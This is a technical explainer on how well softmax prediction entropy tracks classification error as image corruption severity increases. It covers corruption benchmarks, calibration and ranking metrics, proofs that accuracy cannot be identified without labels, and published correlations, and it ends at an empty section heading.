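# How well prediction entropy tracks error as image corruption gets worse

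## Entropy, confidence, corruption severity and three meanings of "tracks error"

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "frog", "truck" or "toucan". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which output a probability for every class and give the most probable one as the answer. A prediction has low entropy if nearly all the probability is on one class, and high entropy if it is spread over many. Many methods treat low entropy as a sign that the answer is right. This is useful in practice because usually nobody labels the pictures a classifier receives once it is in use, so its error rate is unknown, while calculating its entropy takes very little computation.

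Classifiers are often used on images of lower quality than those they were trained on. Sensor noise, blur, fog and heavy compression can all raise the error rate, and stronger corruption generally raises it more. Entropy tends to rise too. It is hard to say how closely the two move together, partly because "entropy tracks error" can mean at least three things, and a classifier can satisfy one of them while failing the others.

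### Softmax outputs, entropy and confidence

The last layer of the network produces one real number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z of all the classes into probabilities p that are positive and add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Prediction entropy is the Shannon entropy of those probabilities:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

With the natural logarithm, entropy is measured in nats. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. This maximum is the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 2.30 nats for 10 classes, 4.61 for 100 and 6.91 for 1,000. Confidence is the largest of the probabilities, max pₖ, which many papers call the maximum softmax probability.

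Confidence usually falls as entropy rises, but the two aren't interchangeable, because confidence depends on a single probability and entropy depends on all of them. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes makes a prediction with confidence 0.5. If the other half of the probability is on one class, entropy is 0.69 nats. If it is spread evenly over the remaining 999 classes, entropy is about 4.15 nats, six times as much. The two measures can also rank a pair of images in opposite orders. A prediction with confidence 0.6 and the rest spread evenly has an entropy of about 3.44 nats, so it is more certain than the prediction split evenly between two classes when measured by confidence, but much less certain when measured by entropy. With ten classes, entropy can vary less at a given confidence. At confidence 0.5, it can only lie between 0.69 and 1.79 nats.

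### The corrupted-image benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from a family of test sets that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and damaged them by algorithm in 15 ways:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
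- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type comes at five severities, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong). One type at one severity is a condition, so the 15 types give 75 conditions, which make up ImageNet-C. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same recipe to the test sets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each hold 10,000 tiny images, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. The corrupted images keep the labels of the clean originals, so error can be measured, and every image appears in every condition, so conditions can be compared on the same content. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because they are meant to be new to the classifier at test time. They also supply four spare types for development (speckle noise, Gaussian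 blur, spatter and saturation), which is why some studies count 16 or 19 types.

The corruptions are imperfectly controlled. Some vary between images at the same severity; for example, every fog pattern is different. ImageNet-C also stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise has slight JPEG artifacts too.

Severity is an index into a list of hand-picked settings for each corruption type. The lists appear in the source code of yamle, a Python library that includes an adapted version of the benchmark's code. For Gaussian noise on large images, the standard deviation rises from 0.08 at severity 1 to 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38, on a scale where pixel values go from 0 to 1. For JPEG compression, the quality setting drops from 25 to 7. The settings aren't matched across types, so two corruptions at severity 3 aren't necessarily equally strong. The lists also change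 with image size. On CIFAR-sized images, Gaussian noise stops at 0.10, which is weaker than severity 2 on large images.

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how far apart the severity levels are. They corrupted photographs from COCO, an object-detection dataset, and compared them with the originals pixel by pixel using the peak signal-to-noise ratio. This is measured in decibels, and a higher value means less damage. At severity 3, the ratio was 15.8 dB for Gaussian noise and 26.7 dB for JPEG compression. JPEG compression at its strongest (24.4 dB) left pictures closer to the originals than Gaussian noise at its weakest (22.3 dB). Elastic transformation did less damage by this measure at severity 3 (18.7 dB) than at severity 2 (12.8 dB).

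Corruptions that damage pixels about equally can still differ in how hard they make images to classify. Fog and brightness at severity 3 have nearly equal ratios in those measurements, 12.3 and 12.9 dB, but Hendrycks and Dietterich say that fog more often hides what the object is. To adjust for unequal difficulty, they divide a classifier's summed error on each corruption type by that of AlexNet, a deep network from 2012. Corruption types that look alike may also become difficult at different severities. For CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, *SwordBench* (2026) reports a visible loss of accuracy from severity 3 under Gaussian noise but only from severity 4 under shot noise.

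So "entropy rises with severity" and "entropy rises with error" are separate claims. Testing the second requires each condition's measured error rate, not its severity number.

### Three meanings of "tracks error"

Suppose a ten-class classifier classifies four pictures under three conditions. For simplicity, the probability outside the predicted class always spreads evenly over the other nine, so confidence determines entropy. Each picture's entry lists the outcome, the confidence and the entropy in brackets.

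| | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | right, 0.75 (1.11) | right, 0.80 (0.94) | right, 0.50 (1.79) |
| Picture 2 | right, 0.75 (1.11) | right, 0.80 (0.94) | wrong, 0.60 (1.55) |
| Picture 3 | right, 0.75 (1.11) | wrong, 0.60 (1.55) | wrong, 0.70 (1.27) |
| Picture 4 | wrong, 0.75 (1.11) | wrong, 0.60 (1.55) | wrong, 0.70 (1.27) |
| Error rate | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Average entropy | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.47 |
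| ECE | 0 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| AURC | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.94 |

**Across conditions.** Average entropy rises from 1.11 to 1.25 to 1.47 nats as the error rate rises from 25% to 50% to 75%. The condition-level correlation between the two is 0.99, so the invented classifier is nearly perfect by that standard. This correlation doesn't show whether entropy tracks error on individual pictures. It also doesn't show what error rate goes with a given entropy, since a high correlation is compatible with any rising straight line.

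**Calibration.** Here the demand is that the numbers mean what they appear to mean: among all predictions with confidence 0.8, 80% should be right, and likewise at every other level. Confidence above the accuracy actually reached is overconfidence, and confidence below it is underconfidence. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number nᵢ of predictions in it:

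ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) · |accᵢ − confᵢ|

In the mild condition, every prediction has confidence 0.75 and three out of four are right, so ECE is zero. In the medium condition, the two predictions at 0.80 are both right (a gap of 0.20, underconfident) and the two at 0.60 are both wrong (a gap of 0.60, overconfident), so ECE is 0.40, the average of the two gaps. Because ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, it does not show on its own whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident. It also depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

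In the **ranking** sense, entropy tracks error if, within one condition, wrong predictions tend to have higher entropy than right ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Ties count one half, as in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026). An AUROC of 0.5 means that entropy carries no information about which predictions are wrong. AUROC is 1, the maximum, in the medium condition. In the mild condition every comparison is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5. In the severe condition the only right prediction has the highest entropy of the four, so AUROC is 0, the worst possible.

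The mild column is perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out the mistake. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out that a classifier that ignores the picture and always outputs the overall class frequencies is also perfectly calibrated but uninformative. The medium column is poorly calibrated but ranks the predictions perfectly. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) explains why fixing one of these problems need not fix the other. A correction that rescales confidence without reordering the predictions can lower ECE, but it leaves the ranking unchanged. Temperature scaling, the most common correction, divides all logits by a constant and can reorder predictions a little, though Rabanser and Papernot found that it barely changed how well confidence ranked them.

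AUROC has a blind spot of its own, which is accuracy. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, note that a method which makes the classifier worse may add mistakes that are easy to spot, and AUROC then goes up. They prefer AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve. Sort the predictions from lowest to highest entropy, accept the first k of them, and call the error rate among those Rₖ. Then average over every possible cut-off:

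AURC = (1/N) Σₖ Rₖ

A lower AURC is better. In the medium condition the four error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2, which average 0.21. This is better than the mild condition's 0.25, despite twice as many errors, because the medium condition's predictions are better sorted. With equally good sorting, the mild condition would score 0.06. AURC therefore depends on both ranking and accuracy, and under corruption it will usually get worse simply because there are more mistakes. *Excess* AURC, one of the measures in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023), subtracts the lowest AURC possible at the classifier's accuracy.

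Ranking by entropy or by confidence makes almost no difference with ten classes and clean images. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and found an AUROC of 0.9233 for entropy and 0.9230 for confidence. That was a single training run, and the two measures have far more room to disagree with a thousand classes.

Pooling images from many conditions can blur these meanings in published results. Pooling all twelve predictions from the table gives an AUROC of 0.79, although the average within the three conditions is exactly 0.5. The pooled figure is higher because it also reflects how well entropy separates easy conditions from hard ones. The mix of corruptions may also determine which score looks best. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) examines this with a standard 50-layer network on ImageNet-C and four scores, including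 entropy and confidence. Of 18 head-to-head comparisons, 14 had the same winner in all 15 corruption types on a first set of images, and 10 of those were certified on a second set.

### What each use of entropy requires

A system that abstains on doubtful images, or passes them to a person, needs its mistakes to have higher entropy than its correct predictions among the images it is currently receiving. If they don't, a strong condition-level correlation between entropy and error is little help.

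A monitoring alarm can work well even if entropy does not rank wrong predictions above correct ones within a condition. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026), for example, uses the entropy of each picture to detect that CIFAR-10 images have become corrupted, with at most 50 clean pictures for reference and no labels. Such an alarm detects a change in entropy, so treating it as a warning about errors assumes that entropy and error rise together across conditions. Estimating the error rate requires something closer to calibration, or a substitute such as average thresholded confidence (ATC), which sets a cut-off on labelled data.

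Ovadia and colleagues want two of these properties together. They write that, ideally, entropy would rise as accuracy falls, and a classifier that is well calibrated on its original data would stay well calibrated as the data shift.

Test-time adaptation goes further and changes the model. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) adjusts a small part of a trained network to lower its entropy on unlabelled test pictures. In support, it reports that on CIFAR-100-C, individual predictions with lower entropy have lower error rates, and that across conditions, stronger corruption brings both higher entropy and higher loss (the penalty that training minimizes). Both patterns can appear in pooled data even when wrong predictions tend to have lower entropy than correct ones within the hardest condition, as they do in the severe column of the table.

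## What can be proved about entropy and error without labels

A simple identity links accuracy to confidence. For any set of images, call average confidence minus accuracy the overconfidence gap. Then:

accuracy = average confidence − overconfidence gap

If we use a classifier's average confidence to estimate its accuracy, the estimate is off by the gap between the two. This is true by definition, for every classifier and every corruption. We can compute average confidence from unlabelled images, but we need labels to measure the gap.

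Perfect calibration makes the gap zero, but the gap can also be zero without it, because overconfidence on some images can cancel underconfidence on others. In the medium column of the table of twelve predictions above, average confidence is 0.70 and accuracy is 0.50, so the gap is 0.20. ECE is 0.40 because overconfidence and underconfidence don't cancel in it. The absolute value of the gap can never exceed ECE.

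With two classes, entropy determines confidence, so the identity carries over to entropy. With more classes, the same entropy can correspond to different accuracies, even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. Suppose such a classifier has 1,000 classes and all its predictions have an entropy of 0.69 nats. If each prediction splits its probability evenly between two classes, half of the predictions are wrong. If each prediction favours one class and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other 999, confidence is about 93.5% and only about 6.5% of the predictions are wrong.

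Estimating accuracy without labels is, in one sense, as hard as calibrating without labels. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) proves for two-class problems that a perfect solution to either would solve the other. If a procedure could perfectly calibrate a classifier on any unlabelled set, we could apply it separately to the images the classifier calls positive and to those it calls negative. Averaging the resulting probabilities that each answer is right would then give the accuracy. Conversely, if a procedure could give the exact accuracy on any unlabelled set, we could apply it to each group of images with the same score. The classifier gives the same answer throughout such a group, so the group's accuracy is the calibrated confidence for that score. This second direction needs a procedure that works on every subset,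 because a method that gets only the total right on one dataset may do so through errors that cancel.

### Equal entropy, opposite answers

With two classes and probability p on one of them, entropy is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Swapping the two class probabilities, p and 1 − p, leaves the entropy unchanged. A prediction of 90% "frog" and 10% "truck" has an entropy of 0.33 nats, and so does a prediction of 10% "frog" and 90% "truck". If the picture shows a frog, the first prediction is right and the second is equally confident but wrong.

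Two classifiers can have the same entropy on every image but different accuracies. Reversing the sign of every logit in a two-class classifier flips every answer, so an accuracy of 93% becomes 7%, but the entropy for every image stays the same. With more than two classes, reordering the probabilities among the classes in any way also preserves entropy. No statistic computed only from entropies, such as an average, a histogram or the share above a threshold, can distinguish the original classifier from the altered one.

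In practice, models with nearly the same entropy can also differ widely in accuracy. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO, an entropy-based adaptation method, five times on ImageNet-C's zoom blur at severity 5, changing only the random seed. Final entropy stayed between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had an accuracy of 34.6%.

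### Why unlabelled images don't determine accuracy

Labelled clean images can rule out a classifier with all its answers reversed, but not a partial reversal that affects only the corrupted images. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) made this precise in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. In their terms, the source is the data used to train and validate a model, and the target is the shifted data the model is later applied to. They assume that the full distribution of images and labels in the source, pₛ(x, y), and the full distribution of images in the target, pₜ(x), are known exactly. The only unknown is pₜ(y|x), the probability of each label for a given target image.

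Under their Proposition 1, the target accuracy of arbitrary classifiers is identifiable if and only if the known distributions, together with any assumptions about the shift, leave only one possible pₜ(y|x).

If pₜ(y|x) is known, the error of any classifier can be calculated. Conversely, suppose that two different versions of pₜ(y|x), A and B, both fit everything known. A classifier can then answer 0 wherever A makes label 1 more likely than B does, and 1 wherever A makes it less likely. Its error rate is higher under A than under B, even though the unlabelled images are identical in both cases. More data wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes perfect knowledge of both distributions. The proof does depend on being free to choose the classifier, since the differences between A and B may cancel out for a particular one.

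A corollary is that no method of estimating accuracy works under every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two standard assumptions:

- **Covariate shift:** the mix of images changes, but each image keeps the same label probabilities, so pₜ(y|x) = pₛ(y|x).
- **Label shift:** the class proportions change, but the images within each class look the same as before, so pₜ(x|y) = pₛ(x|y).

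Assuming either covariate shift or label shift makes accuracy identifiable without labels on the shifted data. One can reweight the classifier's mistakes on source data by how much more or less common each image has become under covariate shift, or each class under label shift. However, the same data can fit both assumptions, and the two resulting accuracy estimates can differ.

An invented example of the kind they describe shows the size of the disagreement. Suppose a network reduces each image to one number x, its feature. In the source, half the images are positive, with features normally distributed around +1.5, and half are negative, with features normally distributed around −1.5. Both distributions have standard deviation 1. The classifier answers "positive" only if x is above 1, which gives an error rate of 15.7%. In the target, 80% of the features follow the distribution centered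 at +1.5 and 20% follow the one centered at −1.5.

Under label shift, 80% of the target images are positive and the error rate is 24.8%. Under covariate shift, the probability that an image is positive given x stays the same, so about 74% of the images are positive, and the error rate is 19.6%. The features, and therefore all the entropies, are the same in both cases, so a method that is right under one assumption is off by 5.2 percentage points under the other. The two error rates are equal, at 6.7%, if the classifier's threshold is 0 instead of 1, so Garg and colleagues' statement that they differ for every classifier is slightly too strong.

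Image corruption doesn't fit label shift or covariate shift well. The benchmarks keep the class proportions fixed and change the images within each class, which is the reverse of label shift. Covariate shift, as Garg and colleagues use it, requires that the source could also have produced every target image. Heavy noise or frosted glass produces images that a clean photo collection doesn't contain, and the source data gives no information about their labels.

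*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a related task, in which a classifier outputs a set of candidate classes that must include the true one at a fixed rate for every class. A method without labels may be justified if a known type of shift determines how the scores are distributed in the target. If the shift is unrestricted, unlabelled images show how the features have moved, but certifying the cut-off for each class requires some labelled target images.

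### Three distortions of a calibrated classifier

The same two clusters can show what happens to entropy when a distortion changes the features. This is again an illustration, not a model of any real network. The classes are equally common, and the threshold is now at 0. The classifier uses the correct probabilities for clean data:

P(positive | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−3x))

The exponent comes from the spread of the clusters and the distance between them. The classifier is perfectly calibrated and 93.3% accurate on clean data, and it doesn't change when the data is distorted.

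| | Clean | Noise | Low contrast | Shift by +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster centres | −1.5 and 1.5 | −1.5 and 1.5 | −0.75 and 0.75 | −0.5 and 2.5 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 93.3% | 77.3% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Average confidence | 93.3% | 93.2% | 85.7% | 91.9% |
| Average entropy (nats) | 0.166 | 0.161 | 0.341 | 0.187 |
| Share right at 95% confidence | 95% | 68% | 99.7% | 49% if "positive", 99.7% if "negative" |

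**Noise** doubles the spread of both clusters, so more features land on the wrong side of zero and accuracy falls to 77.3%. A feature of 0.98 still produces a confidence of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. But because the clusters now overlap more, the true odds are about 2.1 to 1, and such a prediction is right 68% of the time. For any feature value, the true log-odds are a quarter of what the classifier's output implies.

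Average entropy falls slightly, from 0.166 to 0.161 nats, while the error rate more than triples. Noise moves some features closer to the threshold, where entropy is high, and others far from it on either side, where entropy is close to zero. With triple the original spread, the error rate reaches 31% and average entropy falls to 0.126 nats.

**Low contrast** halves both the distance between the clusters and their spread. No feature crosses the threshold, so accuracy stays at 93.3%. But every feature is closer to zero, so the classifier is less confident and average entropy doubles. A prediction at 80% confidence is right 94% of the time.

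The shift adds 1 to every feature. The clusters remain equally separated, and moving the threshold to 1 would restore 93.3% accuracy, but the old threshold now classifies more of the negative cluster as positive. At x = 1, the classifier predicts "positive" with 95.3% confidence, but that point is now midway between the clusters, so the prediction is right only half the time. Predictions made with 80% confidence all have an entropy of 0.50 nats, yet the "positive" ones are right 17% of the time and the "negative" ones 99% of the time.

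Across the four columns, the correlation between average entropy and error rate is about −0.55. The exact value means little because it depends on the choice of distortions, but the example shows that the correlation isn't always positive. A distortion's effect on entropy depends on its kind as well as its strength. Noise adds errors without raising average entropy, while low contrast raises entropy even though the model makes no more errors.

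Of the other two meanings of "tracks error", calibration fails under both noise and low contrast, but ranking holds within each condition, where a prediction with higher entropy is still more likely to be wrong. Low contrast doesn't change the order of the predictions, so AUROC stays exactly the same. Temperature scaling would repair calibration in both cases, but it would have to divide the logits by 4 under noise and multiply them by 2 under low contrast. No single temperature repairs calibration under the shift, because positive answers need less confidence and negative answers need more. Ranking also fails under the shift, since a "negative" that is almost certainly right and a "positive" that is probably wrong can have the same entropy.

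The noise column also gives a sharper example of the identifiability problem. Suppose the features have the distribution that noise produces, but each value of x keeps its old probability of being positive. This would be covariate shift, and the classifier would still be calibrated, so its accuracy would equal its average confidence of 93.2%. When noise blurs the classes together instead, accuracy is 77.3%. The unlabelled features have the same distribution in both cases. Someone who knew that noise was the cause could work out the accuracy from the variance of the features, but they couldn't identify the cause from the features alone. ATC, the threshold method mentioned earlier, also needs an assumption about the kind of shift.

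### Far from the training data

In the illustration, confidence grows without limit as a feature moves away from zero, which is why extra noise could lower entropy. Two well-known results about real networks seem to conflict on whether this happens far from the training data. In one, confidence rises towards 100%, while in the other, predictions drift towards a constant, low-confidence output.

The first is a theorem by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. It covers networks built from the usual convolutions and pooling plus ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

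When an image x is multiplied by a growing number α, the scaled image αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are only finitely many regions. From then on, every logit changes linearly with α, and the logit with the largest slope pulls ahead of the others. Its lead grows without limit, so confidence tends to 1 and entropy to 0. The theorem holds for almost every starting image, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in that final region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Temperature scaling can't prevent the effect, because dividing the logits by a constant only delays it.

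Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because it needs inputs of unlimited size and pixel values lie between 0 and 1. They started from random noise images and increased the scaling factor α until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median α was 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network and 9.9 for a CIFAR-100 network, and scaling by that much usually takes the pixels out of range. But when they forced the scaled images back into the valid range, more than 99% still had a confidence above 95% in both networks, so there are valid images with unjustified high confidence.

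Overconfidence was milder on ordinary noise images. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 0.825 on smoothed noise, lower than the 0.949 on real test images but still very high for images that contain no object. Training the network to be unsure near noise images lowered this average to 0.100, the minimum possible with ten classes. Scaling could still produce 99.9% confidence, at a median factor of 45.3.

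Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found the opposite tendency, with predictions drifting towards one constant output as inputs became less like the training data. This constant is the best prediction that ignores the input. For an ordinary classifier, it equals the class frequencies in the training set. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so its constant has the maximum possible entropy, 2.30 nats.

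To test this, they trained a separate simple classifier to distinguish training images from test images and used its success as a measure of how unusual the test set was. They also measured how far the original network's predictions were from the constant. The predictions were closer to the constant on more unusual test sets, across eight datasets that included CIFAR-10-C and sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes.

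Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the network's layers. A trained layer's weights respond mainly to the small set of directions that training images use. Unusual images produce activity that lies partly outside those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds whatever the input. In their trained networks, these constants alone produced an output close to the class frequencies. The low-contrast column above is a crude version of this, in which every feature moves towards zero and entropy rises.

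Kang and colleagues also prove part of the mechanism for a simplified case, in which a deep two-class ReLU network has no bias terms and is trained by an idealized form of gradient descent. In each layer, a single direction matters, and if the signal along it is small, the final output is small too. They hypothesize that corrupted images lack that signal. Their measurements support this, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

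There were exceptions. Images altered to fool a digit classifier moved its predictions away from the constant, and the signal inside the network grew. The same happened when impulse noise was added to faces in a network that predicts age, although Gaussian blur on the same faces followed the rule. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, and Kang and colleagues suspect it mistook the rough texture for wrinkles. A corruption that resembles a feature the network has learned to detect can therefore strengthen the signal, which would lower entropy in a classifier.

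The two results are compatible because they describe different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues keep the image's pattern fixed and increase its magnitude without limit, while Kang and colleagues study unusual patterns of ordinary magnitude, which their theorem explicitly bounds. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every pixel value doubles the output, so an unusual image can produce a weak output at normal magnitude and a very confident one after enough scaling. Benchmark corruptions keep pixels within the normal range and mostly change the pattern, so the drift towards a constant is the better guide to them, although specific corruptions can go against this tendency.

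The theorem about ReLU networks doesn't cover the many networks, including most transformers, that contain layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard size. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that a single such layer keeps the output of an infinitely wide network bounded, however far the input is from the training data. Without one, a broad class of networks can produce extremely large outputs for some inputs. Bounded logits keep confidence from getting arbitrarily close to 1, but it can still be high. With two classes, a logit gap of 5 gives 99.3% confidence.

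These results don't establish how entropy compares with error as corruption increases. If a ten-class network ends up predicting a uniform distribution for every image, its confidence is 10% and its accuracy on balanced data is about 10%, so it is calibrated again. If it ends up fully confident about images it can't recognize, the overconfidence gap is about 90 percentage points. Most benchmark images lie between the clean data and these extremes, where entropy may rise sooner or later than error does. For those images, the size of the gap has to be measured with labels.

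## Average entropy and error compared across corruption types and severities

Corruption benchmarks include the labels needed to compute error. The simplest way to compare entropy with error is to run one trained classifier on every condition (each corruption type at each severity) and record its average entropy and error rate. Each condition is one point on a scatter plot, and the condition-level correlation measures how closely the points follow a rising line.

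In 2020, Wang and colleagues used a plot of this kind, of entropy against loss on CIFAR-100-C, to support Tent. They describe the rank correlation between the two as strong. They also report a rank correlation of 0.22 between the changes in entropy and loss that adaptation causes, but this doesn't measure how well entropy tracks difficulty in an unadapted model.

Loss also differs from error. The loss on one image is −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class, while the error rate depends only on whether the top class is right. A high-confidence mistake therefore adds much more loss than a low-confidence one, but each counts as one error. If labels occurred exactly as often as the classifier's probabilities imply, average loss would equal average entropy, so the two should be somewhat related.

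### Measured correlations

Four later papers compare entropy and confidence with accuracy itself. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested three networks on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, with 18 corruption types at five severities, or 90 conditions. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (Deng, Suh and colleagues, 2023) used 19 types, or 95 conditions, and added ImageNet-C and CUB-200-C, which contains corrupted photographs of 200 bird species. *MANO* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) tested three residual networks (ResNets, a common convolutional design) on four corrupted datasets. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) extended the 2023 study with two CLIP models and 30 conditions where the corruption depends on the scene's depth.

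The table gives the lowest and highest value among the networks in each study. R², the squared correlation, is the share of the variance in accuracy that a straight line fitted to the points explains. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the conditions, and is 1 if higher entropy always goes with lower accuracy.

| Study | Test set (conditions) | Networks | Entropy, R² | Entropy, rank correlation | Confidence, R² |
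|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C (90) | 3 | 0.872–0.946 | 0.983–0.994 | 0.847–0.935 |
| Yu and colleagues | CIFAR-100-C (90) | 3 | 0.879–0.905 | 0.938–0.980 | 0.899–0.932 |
| Deng and colleagues, 2023 | CIFAR-10-C (95) | 3 | 0.806–0.973 | 0.981–0.995 | 0.811–0.973 |
| Deng and colleagues, 2023 | ImageNet-C (95) | 6 | 0.732–0.964 | 0.909–0.989 | 0.794–0.977 |
| Deng and colleagues, 2023 | CUB-200-C (95) | 3 | 0.319–0.893 | 0.739–0.977 | 0.303–0.892 |
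| Xie and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C (95) | 3 | 0.899–0.945 | 0.987–0.994 | 0.869–0.943 |
| Xie and colleagues | CIFAR-100-C (95) | 3 | 0.884–0.968 | 0.977–0.981 | 0.916–0.971 |
| Xie and colleagues | TinyImageNet-C (75) | 3 | 0.592–0.704 | 0.842–0.935 | 0.670–0.757 |
| Xie and colleagues | ImageNet-C (95) | 3 | 0.963–0.967 | 0.991–0.992 | 0.979–0.983 |
| Deng and colleagues, 2025 | ImageNet-C (95) | 5 | 0.355–0.958 | – | 0.543–0.970 |
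| Deng and colleagues, 2025 | 3D corruptions (30) | 5 | 0.853–0.956 | – | 0.914–0.983 |

On the three standard benchmarks, R² for entropy is usually between 0.85 and 0.97, and the listed rank correlations are all above 0.9. All four papers promote other measures and include entropy and confidence as baselines. But neither baseline has settings to tune, so it would have been hard to make them look worse than they are.

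On datasets with 100 or more classes, confidence usually has a slightly more linear relationship with error than entropy does. On CIFAR-10-C, the two are about even. Yu and colleagues used a straight-line fit to predict a ResNet-18's error on CIFAR-100-C from each measure. The residuals from the two fits had a correlation of 0.98, so the measures mispredict error in the same places, and using both would add almost nothing to the prediction.

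Even at an R² of 0.9, error rates can fall several percentage points from the fitted line. If error rates vary across conditions with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the typical distance from the line is 4.7 points at an R² of 0.9 and 8.9 points at 0.65. R² also depends on the choice of conditions. A benchmark that ranges from very mild to very severe corruption has more variance in error rate, so the same typical distance from the line gives a higher R².

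Rank correlation is often much higher than R², which suggests that the relation between entropy and error is curved. For RepVGG-A0, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10-C, the 2023 paper by Deng and colleagues gives entropy a rank correlation of 0.981 but an R² of 0.806. Predictions are least reliable under the hardest conditions. Yu and colleagues found that every method they tried worked well on CIFAR-100-C with a ResNet-50 while error was below 40%, but that average confidence often underestimated error above that level. Deng and colleagues also report poor predictions on hard test sets, but theirs underestimated accuracy. Their use of a probit scale, which stretches values near 0 and 1, may explain the difference.

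Evidence is mixed on whether a line fitted to one set of corruptions holds for others. In the 2023 study, Deng and colleagues built 200 test sets from CIFAR-10, each with three corruptions drawn at random from ten unfamiliar ones and applied at random strengths. The average confidence of a ResNet-20 on these sets stayed close to the line from CIFAR-10-C. Xie and colleagues applied the same ten corruptions to ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. The average confidence of a ResNet-18 on these images followed a different trend from the one on ImageNet-C. Because both the photographs and the corruptions differed from those in ImageNet-C, either could explain the change in trend.

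### Networks and datasets with weak correlations

For some models, entropy tracks error much worse than the averages indicate. In a 2023 test on CUB-200-C, the R² between entropy and error was 0.839 for a ResNet-50 but 0.319 for a ResNet-101, a deeper network of the same design. On ImageNet-C, the R² was 0.964 for ViT, a standard vision transformer, and 0.732 for Swin, another transformer.

ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, has the most puzzling results. Its R² for entropy on ImageNet-C was 0.866 in Deng and colleagues (2023) but 0.355 in Deng and colleagues (2025), although both papers report the same network size and the same 95 conditions. The two studies may have used different trained weights, since the public library they drew on offers several sets for this network. The network's design alone can't explain the low 2025 result, because ConvNeXt reached 0.939 on the 3D corruptions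 in the same study, and Xie and colleagues found that average confidence worked particularly well for ConvNeXt networks across their tests.

Xie and colleagues also provide the clearest contrast between datasets. With the same three network designs, R² for entropy was about 0.96 on ImageNet-C and about 0.65 on TinyImageNet-C. The number of classes can't explain the lower value, because TinyImageNet-C has only 200 classes and ImageNet-C has 1,000. Their TinyImageNet-C figures for confidence may contain a copying mistake, because the ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 rows are identical to three decimals. The entropy figures differ between the two rows.

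Part of the explanation may be that an inaccurate classifier often assigns most images to a few classes. If it does so confidently, average entropy stays low, because entropy is calculated separately for each image and doesn't reflect how often each class is predicted. In 2023, Deng and colleagues tested a measure that corrects for this by subtracting average entropy from the entropy of the average prediction, which is high when the classifier predicts all classes evenly. On CUB-200-C, this correction raised the mean rank correlation with accuracy from 0.885 to 0.995. Uneven use of classes isn't the whole problem, though, because the same measure had an R² of only 0.449 for ConvNeXt on ImageNet-C in the 2025 study.

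### How severity can inflate the correlation

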